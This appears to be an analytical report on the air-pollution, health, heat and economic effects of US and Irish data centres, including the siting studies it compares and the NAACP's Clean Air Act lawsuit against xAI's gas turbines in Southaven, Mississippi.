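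Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The council opposes on-site power plants and paid for the report. The regulator had approved the turbines, and it admits in the rebuttal that it has no expertise in health-impact studies. Internal messages reported in *Emails Show Virginia Regulators Downplayed Data Center Health Concerns* (Wittenberg, 2026) show the agency rushing to find flaws in the analysis. The emails bear on how far residents should trust the regulator, but they do not affect its figures for the turbines' emissions, which are the best available. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) said that the regulator had addressed compliance, while the report was about health.

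### Deaths far from the data centre

Local officials and companies usually call the town or county where a data centre stands its "host community". This community considers the proposal, may collect taxes, and is supposed to bear the burdens in return. In the health models, some of those burdens fall on people outside it.

Chen and colleagues find a systematic mismatch between where data centres are concentrated and where powering them causes the most deaths. Virginia and Texas have the largest demand, but their death rates are about half those of most Midwestern states. Kansas, South Dakota, Missouri and Arkansas have high rates and relatively few data centres. When demand rises in Virginia, the generators that respond are probably in the Ohio Valley, where old coal and gas plants are common. Further west, high levels of ammonia in the air, much of it from farming, help turn the plants'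 emissions into particles.

Iowa is near the top of every list. The other top states are less certain, because MIT's release names Nevada where Edwards names Nebraska, which fits the Midwestern pattern better.

Who suffers most also depends on whether one compares numbers of deaths or death rates. The Northeast, Mid-Atlantic and Midwest have the most deaths because more people live there. Muller's maps of air damage likewise highlight big cities such as Houston, Chicago and Pittsburgh. Environmental justice is mostly about rates, because having few neighbors does not lower the risk to a resident of rural Iowa.

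The COBRA projection shows the same pattern in dollars per household. The burden in the most affected county is about 200 times that in the least affected, partly because the lowest figure is close to zero. The most affected county's burden is some $330 a year, about seven times the national average of $47. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres across the state line. In an earlier version of the projection, all ten of the worst-affected counties had household incomes below the national median. Most had no large data centres, and so no tax revenue from them.

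Data centres with their own turbines harm people closer to the site, but most of the harm still falls outside the host county. Loudoun County receives 17 per cent of the total exposure from the Vantage site. Neighbouring Fairfax, with nearly three times as many people, receives 38 per cent, and Maryland and the District of Columbia together receive another 32 per cent. In the worst-affected census tracts, 40 per cent of residents are Hispanic, four times the share in Virginia as a whole, yet the typical household earns $136,000, well above the state's median.

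This is mainly a problem of procedural justice. Residents of Sterling can at least lobby their county board, and some have. A family living downwind of a coal plant in West Virginia has no hearing to attend when a Virginia county approves a data centre, and is unlikely to know that the decision affects them. Payments or parks for the host community would not help that family, but cleaner power plants would, as would a permit process that counted harm across state lines.

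### Low carbon and clean air are different targets

Companies that try to reduce their environmental impact usually focus on cutting carbon emissions, which does not reliably reduce the harm to health from air pollution. The study that made the COBRA projection estimated the costs of training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 at 13 US locations. Electricity would cost around $2 million at most of them, while the health cost would range from $0.23 million in Oregon to $2.5 million in Iowa, where it would exceed the electricity bill.

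They also simulated how one large technology company could share work among its US sites, with each site taking on up to 50 per cent more than its usual load. Sending work wherever carbon dioxide emissions were lowest cut emissions by 7 per cent but raised the estimated health cost by 3 per cent. Sending it wherever the harm to health was lowest cut the health cost by 26 per cent, from $393 million to $290 million, and slightly reduced both carbon emissions and the electricity bill. Real savings would be smaller, because some work cannot move and the hourly estimates of harm are rough. Still, companies can choose where to train models, and the usual carbon disclosures do not currently show how that choice affects the health of people downwind.

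### How much of the harm comes from AI

All the national estimates cover data centres of every kind, including those that store email, process payments and stream films. Muller attributes 15 per cent of their electricity to AI, which gives 38 TWh and $3.7 billion in damage for 2025. Air pollution accounts for about $0.7 billion of that damage and roughly 70 deaths. The 15 per cent share is probably too low by now. If AI used a quarter to a third of the electricity, as the growth figures and chip counts suggest, the damage would be $6 billion to $8 billion and the deaths 115 to 150. In Muller's data, 121 cryptocurrency mines use 20 per cent of the electricity and cause a quarter of the damage, which is more than he attributes to AI.

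Muller then compares AI's damage with its possible benefits. If AI raised US output by 1 per cent, the damage would equal about 1 per cent of the gain. If it raised output by only 0.1 per cent, the damage would be about 12 per cent of the gain. In both cases the benefits far exceed the damage, and they would still exceed it if AI's share of the electricity were twice as large.

But Muller's state figures suggest that the gains and the harm go to different people. California's data centres produce 37 per cent of the industry's GDP and cause 2 per cent of the damage. North Dakota's earn $121 million and cause $665 million of damage.

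## Maps of who lives near data centres

Muller's totals are by state, so they do not show who lives near a data centre. Two American teams have matched lists of sites to census figures, and their main findings conflict. One reports more people of colour near data centres than in the typical American neighbourhood, while the other reports that companies do not systematically put data centres in poorer or less white places. Much of the conflict arises because the first team studied existing sites, while the second also counted sites that companies plan to open by 2030.

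### Two American studies

*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) was written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network that follows federal environmental policy. Hampton and Nost used an archived EPA screening tool to find 550 data centres with environmental permits, just under 10 per cent of the US total by their count. About 4 million people live within one mile of them. Compared with the national median, these residents were more likely to be people of colour and their air contained more PM2.5, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot, but they were not usually poorer.

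Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used a commercial list of 5,105 past and planned campuses. They compared the census tracts that contain a data centre with all the tracts that do not, using 2020 census figures throughout. These are the averages:

| | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned 2026–2030 | Tracts without |
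|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,200 | $112,900 | $91,600 | about $85,700 |
| In poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Rural share of residents | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues write in their abstract that data centres are not systematically in communities with lower incomes, more poverty or a higher non-white share. Their table supports this on income and poverty in every period, but on race only for the newer sites. The tracts that received a data centre between 2010 and 2023 were eight percentage points less white than the rest, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance across 728 tracts. For 2024 and 2025 the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and planned sites are in slightly whiter tracts than average.

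The two studies mostly agree about existing data centres, although their summaries appear to contradict each other. People of colour are over-represented nearby, and residents there are no poorer than other Americans.

### How the method changes the answer

Hampton and Nost's sample skews urban. Four million people live within a mile of its 550 sites, which works out to about 7,300 per site, or roughly 900 per square kilometre. That is more than twice the density of the tracts where companies plan to build, and the true density must be higher because many of the one-mile circles overlap. The tool found sites by an industry code that covers data processing and hosting in general, so a few may not be data centres in the usual sense.

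American cities have a higher share of residents of colour and dirtier air than the country as a whole, so a comparison with the national median would show a disparity around almost any urban business. When Hampton and Nost ranked neighbourhoods against their own states instead, the racial differences in pollution shrank but did not disappear. *Methodological Design Choices Can Affect Air Pollution Exposure Disparity Estimates* documents the same problem for farm pollution in California, where the choice of study area and reference population could change both the size and the order of the racial gaps.

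Another weakness of the tract method is that it treats people just outside a facility's host tract as if they lived far away. In *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, Mohai and Saha (2007) found that 49 per cent of US hazardous waste facilities were within a quarter of a mile of the edge of their census tract, and 71 per cent were within half a mile. Host tracts also ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7,500 square miles, and most residents of a very large tract may never see the facility. When Mohai and Saha measured distance instead, they found much larger racial disparities than earlier national studies had.

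If the same holds for data centres, the eight-point gap for 2010 to 2023 is probably an underestimate. For the planned sites, the direction of the error is unknown, because their tracts are large and rural and a tract average reveals little about the few households next to the site.

The table's tract averages also give equal weight to a tract with one small data centre and a tract with twenty large ones. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues expect about 65 openings a month from 2026 to 2030, or some 3,900 campuses in only 705 tracts.

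Neither study can show whether the data centres or the current residents came first. Mohai and Saha describe two ways the same pattern could arise. A company may build where land is cheap and residents have little political influence, or the facility may lower property values so that better-off white residents leave and poorer families move in. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' table cannot distinguish between these explanations because it uses 2020 demographics even for a site that opened in 2010. The second explanation seems less likely for data centres, since economists find that house prices rise in the counties that host them. But a county average could hide a fall on the streets closest to the site.

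A better test would compare each site with places that a company seriously considered and did not choose. Neither team had that information.

National averages can also be accurate without describing what happens in a particular town. Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center* describes developers who turned to a rural Black area of South Carolina's ACE Basin after a mostly white community had stopped a project. One such move barely changes an average over 705 tracts. Hampton and Nost's sample includes only sites with permits, so it leaves out xAI's site in Memphis, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown.

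### Washington State, Dublin and England

The national finding does not hold in every state. The non-profit Front and Centered mapped 81 data centres in Washington State and found more than half of them in the tracts with the highest shares of people of colour, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers*. Nearly half were in tracts that score 7 or above on the state's map of environmental health risks. The map sorts tracts into ten equal groups, so about 40 per cent of all tracts score 7 or more, which is not much less than the share of data centres.

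Studies of siting outside the United States are scarce. *Nearly 90% of Dublin’s data centres are in economically-deprived areas* (Newell, 2026), a study for the think tank TASC, has the best local data among them. It matched 97 active or planned buildings around Dublin to an official deprivation index, which classes small areas by measures such as employment and education, not by race. Of the 97 buildings, 84 were in areas that the index rates below average.

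Newell counts 84 of the 97 data centre buildings as being in deprived areas, but some of these areas are only "marginally below average". Two of them, both in Clondalkin, contain 31 buildings, so at most 53 buildings, or 55 per cent, can be in areas classed as disadvantaged or very disadvantaged. Newell also gives no figure for Dublin as a whole, and roughly half of all areas fall below average on an index like this. The pattern still looks real, since 84 of 97 is far more than half, but it depends on a few places. Three of the 18 small areas in the study contain 50 of the 97 buildings, so a handful of decisions about where to put industrial land could have produced most of the result.

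Newell's explanation is that the edge of Dublin has affordable land with room for power and fibre connections. American companies move to the countryside for much the same reason, but the cheap land around Dublin tends to be in poorer suburbs.

In England, deprivation may help a site's application to become an "AI Growth Zone", an area where the government wants developers to build data centres. The government looks favourably on sites that promise jobs and investment for local people, and Frontier Economics' *Power, pipes and people* suggests that this case may be easier to make in relatively deprived areas. If officials choose such areas as a result, a map of English data centres in ten years could look like Dublin's by design. Whether that would be an injustice depends on whether local people get the promised jobs and investment.

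### Dirty air and heat near a site

Hampton and Nost used general air quality indicators, which, as they acknowledge, include pollution from traffic, factories and everything else in the neighbourhood. Their maps therefore do not show that data centres caused the bad air around them. A data centre's contribution is usually small. Even the Vantage turbines in Virginia would add only about 2 per cent to the PM2.5 already in the air at the worst-affected place, and most data centres have no turbines, only backup generators that seldom run. Hampton and Nost did establish that many of these neighbourhoods already have a lot of pollution, which matters to anyone deciding whether to permit more.

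The power stations that supply data centres may be a bigger source of racial inequality than the data centres themselves. *High populations near fossil fuel energy infrastructure across the supply chain* compared who lives within 1.6 kilometres of wells, refineries, pipelines and power plants. The share of residents living that close was 1.19 times as high in mostly Black census blocks as in mostly white ones, and 1.33 times as high in mostly Hispanic blocks. Studies that count only the people living near data centres leave out those living near this infrastructure.

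Data centres may also warm the land around them. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used 6,733 satellite readings of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 around data centres outside dense cities. For each site, they subtracted the average for the five years before it opened from the monthly temperature afterwards. The land was 2.07°C warmer on average, and the largest rise was 9.1°C. They detected some warming up to 10 kilometres away, and 343 million people live within that distance.

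General climate change does not explain the result, because the estimate is almost the same with a one-year baseline (2.03°C) as with a ten-year one (2.12°C). But Marinoni and colleagues had no matched sites without data centres, so they cannot separate the effect of running computers from the effect of replacing a field with roofs and car parks. Satellites measure the temperature of surfaces, and a large flat roof gets hot in the sun whether or not the computers inside are running. The blogger Andy Masley makes this objection and calculates that waste heat could account for at most 3 per cent of the warming.

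A rough calculation supports this. The average American data centre that opened between 2010 and 2023 has a capacity of 21 megawatts. Spread over the 4.5-kilometre radius within which the preprint reports warming of at least 1°C, that is a third of a watt per square metre. Sunlight delivers about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

Two other details make the result hard to accept. The warming appears as a sudden step in the month a data centre opens, yet builders clear land and put up roofs long before then, and operators usually install servers gradually. Marinoni and colleagues also describe the more than 11,000 locations on their list as "AI hyperscalers", the giant campuses of the largest companies. A commercial database of data centres of every kind worldwide has about 13,000, so most of the sites on the list must be ordinary ones.

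Smaller claims about heat are more believable. DW reports that research in Phoenix, Arizona, found surfaces up to 9°C warmer and air up to 2°C warmer near a large data centre, with effects reaching about half a kilometre. Warming over that distance would matter to nearby residents, but not to 343 million people.

Word In Black linked the preprint to the fact that Black Americans are 52 per cent more likely than white Americans to live in urban heat islands. It described the preprint's sites as being across the United States, but they are worldwide, and the preprint contains no data on race. The link is a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has tested.

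### How much location matters to total pollution

Where companies build also affects how much pollution the country gets in total, since some grids are dirtier than others. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues split the growth in pollution into a part due to more data centres (scale) and a part due to different places (composition):

ΔE = Σ (φ × mean δ × ΔQ) + Σ (φ × mean Q × Δδ)

Here E is total pollution and Q is the electricity that all data centres use. For each data centre, φ is the pollution from one more megawatt-hour on its grid and δ is its share of Q. "Mean" is the average of the first and last years' values, and Δ is the change between them. The first sum measures scale and the second measures composition.

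Suppose data centres draw on two grids, one emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the other 0.6. Their electricity use grows from 100 megawatt-hours, split evenly, to 1,000, with 60 per cent from the dirtier grid. Emissions rise from 50 tonnes to 520. Using averages of the starting and final values, higher electricity use accounts for 0.51 × 900 = 459 tonnes of the increase, and the shift to the dirtier grid accounts for (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.1 × 550 = 11 tonnes, or about 2 per cent.

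The scale of data centres accounts for about 97 per cent of the projected growth in their carbon emissions and local air pollution damage from 2024 to 2030, and their location for about 3 per cent. From 2010 to 2025, changes in location lowered carbon emissions by about 4 per cent and local damage by 12 per cent.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies nudging companies towards better locations would do little. That goes further than their evidence does.

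The split describes companies' announced plans, in which the mix of places barely changes, so it does not measure what deliberately changing that mix could achieve. By the paper's figures, one more megawatt-hour causes $3.76 of local air-pollution damage in the cleanest of 13 grid regions and $17.06 in the dirtiest. Sending a large share of new data centres to the cleaner regions could therefore cut the damage to health substantially, at least until the extra demand changed how those regions generate power.

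The projected total is also very uncertain. If companies built everything they had announced by March 2026, data centres would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times McKinsey's projection of 606 TWh. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues call their figure an outer bound. They also write that carbon emissions would rise 61-fold from 2024, which does not fit their other numbers. Electricity use would grow about ninefold from their 2025 estimate of 230 TWh, and emissions should grow by nearly the same factor because their method holds each grid's pollution per unit of electricity constant. This possible error makes little difference to the split between scale and location.

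### Bargaining in sparsely populated places

The clearest trend in the table and other counts is the move to rural areas. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* reports that 87 per cent of operating data centres are in urban areas, but 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39 per cent of the planned sites are in counties that now have no data centres.

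A data centre with fewer neighbours exposes fewer people to noise and exhaust. But Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that a county with few people is also likely to have fewer of the lawyers, planners and experienced officials needed to negotiate good terms with a very large company. They offer this as a plausible inference and do not test it. A Brookings analysis of rural communities supports it in general terms, describing negotiations as often lopsided and noting that developers seek confidentiality agreements with local officials.

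Rural counties may have more leverage than they realise. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that the largest technology companies choose sites for power, land and fibre, and that state incentives come to about 2 per cent of construction spending in counties with their campuses. A county may therefore be giving up tax revenue to attract a campus it would have got anyway. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 financial year.

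### Jobs, house prices and electricity bills

Companies build data centres in places that are already doing well, which makes it harder to tell whether the neighbours gain. In their employment research for Brookings, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found that counties with data centres had been growing faster than others before the data centres arrived. They therefore compared places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled, using about 1,500 facilities and 52 cancelled projects. Employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over the first decade, but from a small base, and a typical county gained 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the findings are not especially favourable to the industry.

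Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found larger effects by comparing counties before and after a data centre opened. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that employment rose by about 3.5 per cent and wages by about 5 per cent. In a county with 50,000 jobs, 3.5 per cent is 1,750 jobs, roughly ten times Bahar and Wright's figure. Some of the difference may come from earlier growth that the data centre did not cause.

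Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to isolate the effect of data centres on American counties with a statistical method called a shift-share instrument. They predicted each county's data-centre growth from its distance to a long-haul fibre node and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, both fixed long before the growth took place. They multiplied these by the growth of data centres abroad, which no single American county could have caused. They found that employment, the number of businesses, incomes and house prices all rose between 1995 and 2020. Construction jobs rose most in the early years and then fell back.

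The 1980 college share is a weak point, because well-educated cities prospered after 1995 for many reasons besides data centres. One version of the estimates implies that having a data centre raised a county's total employment by nearly 20 per cent, which is hard to believe when the buildings employ so few people. A revised version of the paper replaces the college share with terrain and access points to the fibre network, and still finds gains in jobs and wages.

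The May version gives the effect on electricity prices of each 2.7-fold increase in a county's data-centre revenue as 0.009, and labels it a percentage change. The figure is almost certainly in dollars per kWh, which makes the effect about 0.9 cents, or 8 per cent of the 2020 price, rather than 0.9 per cent. The same version lists the average price change over 25 years as 0.038. American prices actually rose from about 7 cents per kWh to nearly 11, an increase of 3.7 cents, or more than 50 per cent, so 0.038 is plausible in dollars but not as a percentage change.

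When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effects on electricity prices and construction jobs nearly vanished. The effect on total employment shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while house prices still rose. Data centres may have happened to grow in states with rising electricity prices. Or utilities may spread the cost over a whole state or region, so that counties without a data centre pay too and the comparison cannot detect it. The second explanation fits what happened in PJM, a regional electricity market covering 65 million people in 13 states. Brookings reports that PJM's power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, and that data centres accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase. That is about $8 billion, or some $125 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. Yue and Zeng put the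 rise in local prices at about 5 per cent where they could measure it cleanly.

Yue and Zeng also found that metropolitan counties gained jobs and new businesses, because they already had the contractors, engineers and suppliers that a data centre needs. Counties outside metropolitan areas, where most new sites are planned, had no measurable growth in either, only a small fall in unemployment. They may still collect more tax, depending on the deal they made.

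## Court and permit records: xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which Hampton and Nost's map left out, ran on gas turbines for about a year before the county permitted any of them. Lawyers opposing the company have since documented that site and a larger one nearby, using regulators' emails, aerial photographs and neighbours' accounts. These records are good evidence of what xAI installed and when. They are much weaker evidence of how much pollution people breathed.

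### Memphis: turbines first, permits later

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 in a former appliance factory in south-west Memphis, a few miles from Boxtown. The site needed more power than the local grid could supply at once, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. A company with its own turbines can start computing without waiting years for a full grid connection, which is also why Vantage installed them in Virginia.

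In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Memphis mayor Paul Young said only 15 were running. The law center then published thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat. None had an air permit, because the Shelby County Health Department considered portable turbines exempt for their first 364 days. That July the department permitted 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts and capped their nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions at 87 tons a year.

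The NAACP and a local environmental group appealed against the permit. The county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online chronology of the dispute. The board found the appeal moot, meaning there was no longer a live question to settle, which left open whether xAI had broken the law by running the earlier turbines.

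On 15 January 2026 the EPA published new nationwide emission standards for gas turbines. Some operators had argued that a turbine on a trailer was a "nonroad engine", a category for movable machinery that needs no site permit. The EPA declined to treat turbines that way, so portability alone does not exempt a turbine from the permit rules. The rule also set looser NOx limits for turbines in temporary use.

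The EPA set a rule for a class of machines and made no finding about xAI, though campaigners sometimes describe the rule as a decision about the company. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page on the case by the environmental law group Earthjustice, captions thermal footage from Mississippi as showing turbines at work nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that they needed permits. Whether a particular plant needs a permit still depends on its size and on state rules.

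### Southaven: a power plant on trailers

xAI put its second data centre, Colossus 2, in Memphis as well, but built the power plant for it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from Boxtown. That put the turbines under a different regulator. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) reproduces the emails. On 25 July 2025 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to generate power there. Four days later the department sent its answer. It considered the turbines exempt from permits because each sat on a trailer, which made it mobile, and would stay less than 12 months, which made it temporary.

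The first three arrived on 1 August, and the number kept growing.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Consultant's emails to the regulator |
| 31 October 2025 | 18, at least 9 of them running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| Summer 2026 | 69 | Company update |

Together, the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts. Satellite images still showed 27 on 7 April 2026, a week before the NAACP sued, so xAI added about 42 after that. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI, is building a permanent plant on the site to replace the turbines, with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

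The permanent plant went through the permit process, including a public hearing, which the temporary turbines never had. According to *Primary documents*, nobody spoke in favour of it at the hearing on 17 February 2026. The state's permit board approved the plant unanimously on 10 March. Residents had the say that procedural justice calls for, but it did not change the result.

### The exemption in dispute

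Mississippi requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of air pollution, unless the source is on a list of 15 exclusions. The list includes mobile sources but, according to the NAACP, not temporary ones. If that is right, the regulator's point about 12 months has no legal force by itself, and the exemption depends entirely on whether the turbines are mobile.

Under the Clean Air Act, mobile sources are things like cars, trains and construction equipment. A turbine on a trailer can be moved, but it stays in place while it generates power. The EPA's turbine standards define a turbine as stationary if it is not meant to move while it operates, and the definition expressly covers turbines mounted on a vehicle for portability. Mississippi's position was that being on a trailer made a turbine a mobile source.

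The NAACP also points out that xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed gas lines and at least ten transformers, and that some of the exhaust stacks are as tall as a three-storey building. The permanent plant on the same site could use much of that equipment, which weakens this evidence. The timetable is stronger evidence against calling the turbines temporary. In July 2026 the regulator let xAI keep some of them for another five months because the permanent ones were late, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* reports that the last will be removed in July 2027. By then the site will have depended on temporary turbines for nearly two years, even if no single machine stayed that long.

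With the regulator's agreement, the exemption let xAI skip two sets of requirements for its temporary turbines. The first applies to major sources, which are plants that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Before building one, the owner must show by computer modelling that it will not push air pollution over federal limits. The plant must also have the best available pollution controls, and the public must have a chance to comment. The second requires strict controls on any plant that could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

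### What a citizen suit is

The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision lets a private person or group sue a company for breaking an emission limit or running without a required permit. For most violations, the plaintiff must notify the company, the state and the EPA 60 days before suing, which gives the authorities time to act. If the EPA or the state is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, the private suit cannot go ahead. A plaintiff who wins can get a court order to stop the violation or clean up, and civil penalties, which go to the government.

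This gives residents a claim they can enforce in court, which Clinton's environmental justice order did not. But the claim has to be about permits and emissions. The NAACP notes in its complaint that about 39 per cent of Southaven's residents and more than half of those in neighbouring Horn Lake are Black, but its legal case does not depend on residents' race.

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sent their notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech 60 days later, on 14 April. They want the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation running from 1 August 2025 to the end of October 2026 would come to about $57 million, less than a day and a half of the maximum payments Anthropic agreed to make for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre. The NAACP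 alleges several violations, so the total could be higher, but an order to stop the turbines would matter far more to xAI than the fine.

Plaintiffs in federal court have to show that the violation affects them, so the complaint describes individual members. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines hears them indoors and has had to wear earplugs at night. A couple five and a half miles away, one of whom has been hospitalized with breathing problems, use their garden less and have talked about moving. Another member worries about his existing health conditions. None of them blames the turbines for an illness, and such a link would be very hard to prove with pollution of this kind.

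On 6 May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction that would shut the turbines down while the case continues, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

### The government tries to end the suit

In June the Justice Department asked, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, to join the case as a plaintiff, formally on the same side as the NAACP, in order to have it dismissed. The Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA administrator, whom the department had left out. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the department corrected this apparent mistake in July by adding the administrator, Lee Zeldin. The EPA was then seeking to dismiss the case, although its January rule had helped the NAACP's argument.

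The government argued that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch under Article II of the Constitution, and that a private suit therefore cannot continue over its objection. It also called the data centre a matter of "paramount national security".

This argument could apply well beyond Southaven. Nearly every major federal environmental statute has a citizen-suit provision, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. If the government could end any of these suits, residents would have no recourse when an administration chose not to enforce the law. Another firm, Beveridge & Diamond, writes in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* that the question could quickly reach the Supreme Court.

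The court postponed the injunction hearing set for 24 August. By early October, Judge Debra Brown had not issued a written order on the government's request. The Justice Department treated the delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, which it asked to pause the case.

On 19 October, Judge Brown let the government join the suit but refused to let it end the suit. She reasoned that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act" (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). The government had complained of being denied a place in the case, so her order probably removes much of the basis for that appeal. Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that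 the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

### The ruling on "mobile sources"

On 30 October Judge Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits are constitutional because people who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the president's power. She also held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, which adopt the federal ones.

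xAI had argued that it relied on what the state told it. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the judge accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. The reliance may still help xAI if the case reaches penalties, since courts can take a defendant's good faith into account. It is a better excuse for the first 27 turbines, which xAI installed before the EPA's January rule, than for the ones it added after the NAACP had sued.

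No court has yet found that xAI violated the Clean Air Act. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The NAACP still has to prove how much the turbines could emit, and the judge would then have to decide on a remedy. But the ruling removed xAI's most important legal defence, since without the exemption a plant of this size very likely needed a permit.

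Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP. In late November, Earthjustice's case page listed no developments after the 30 October ruling and no decision on the injunction that the NAACP had requested more than six months earlier. xAI has been free to run the turbines in the meantime.

### How much the turbines emit

The NAACP estimated that each year the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx, 180 tons of fine particles, 580 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde. The NOx estimate is nearly seven times the threshold for a major source, and the formaldehyde estimate is almost twice the threshold for hazardous pollutants. By November the alleged totals had grown to more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* in Tom's Hardware.

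These figures estimate what the turbines could emit, which is the legal test, and they probably overstate actual emissions. A thermal camera on a plane showed at least nine of the 18 turbines on site running on 31 October 2025, though it is unclear whether that was a typical day. The Vantage turbines in Virginia emitted less than half of their NOx limit in 2025. The difference between potential and actual emissions hardly affects the legal question, because 15 per cent of 1,700 tons would still be over the threshold, but it matters a great deal for the neighbours' health. The public has no continuous readings from the stacks that would show actual emissions.

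Much of the NOx is due to the type of pollution control. Selective catalytic reduction passes the exhaust over a catalyst with ammonia, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. xAI fitted it to 14 of the 27 turbines, but those are the small ones and account for only 182 of the 495 megawatts. The others use water injection, which cools the flame so that less NOx forms, but this generally reduces emissions less than the catalyst does.

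The Memphis permit suggests how much better controls can reduce emissions. Shelby County allowed 87 tons of NOx from 247 megawatts, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's estimate for Southaven is about 3.4 tons per megawatt, roughly ten times as much. The Memphis figure is a limit and the Southaven figure is an opponent's estimate, so the true ratio could be smaller. Still, this comparison is the strongest reason to think that the exemption made a practical difference to air quality.

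### What people breathed

Readings of the surrounding air are harder to interpret. The NAACP says that monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years, and that the number of high-ozone days in DeSoto has been rising since 2019. xAI replies that the government has designated the area as meeting the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. Both can be true, because a designation can lag years behind monitor readings. The rise in ozone began five years before xAI's first turbine arrived, so the company cannot have caused most of it. But the readings do show that xAI put its turbines in an area that already had an ozone problem.

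Nitrogen dioxide (NO2), the part of NOx that irritates the lungs, would be more direct evidence, but the readings conflict. *Time* magazine reported in 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had compared satellite data from before and after xAI arrived in Memphis and found that peak NO2 around the data centre was 79 per cent higher afterwards. The City of Memphis commissioned ground-level air tests in June 2025 at sites including Boxtown, and announced that no pollutant had reached a dangerous level. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests had left out ozone.

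A satellite measures all the NO2 between it and the ground, averaged over an area several kilometres across, so it can miss a plume in one street or pick up NO2 from traffic and other industry. A ground sampler measures what people breathe, but only in one place, and it may be upwind of the turbines during a few days of sampling. Peaks also vary more than averages, so a large rise in the peak may not mean a large rise in what residents breathe over a year. A sample below the danger level doesn't show that the turbines added no pollution. Neither result settles the matter, but a year of continuous NO2 readings on several sides of each plant, together with hourly records of which turbines were running, probably would.

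Cork and Dominici estimate the health damage from the Southaven plant at tens of millions of dollars a year. Cork told the Harvard Chan School in an interview that the people most affected would tend to have lower incomes, more asthma and greater social vulnerability. The pair's Virginia figures work out to about $15 million in damage per death. At that rate, $20 million to $90 million a year would mean between one and six deaths annually. If the Southaven estimate, like the Virginia one, assumes emissions at the permit limit, the actual damage is probably lower.

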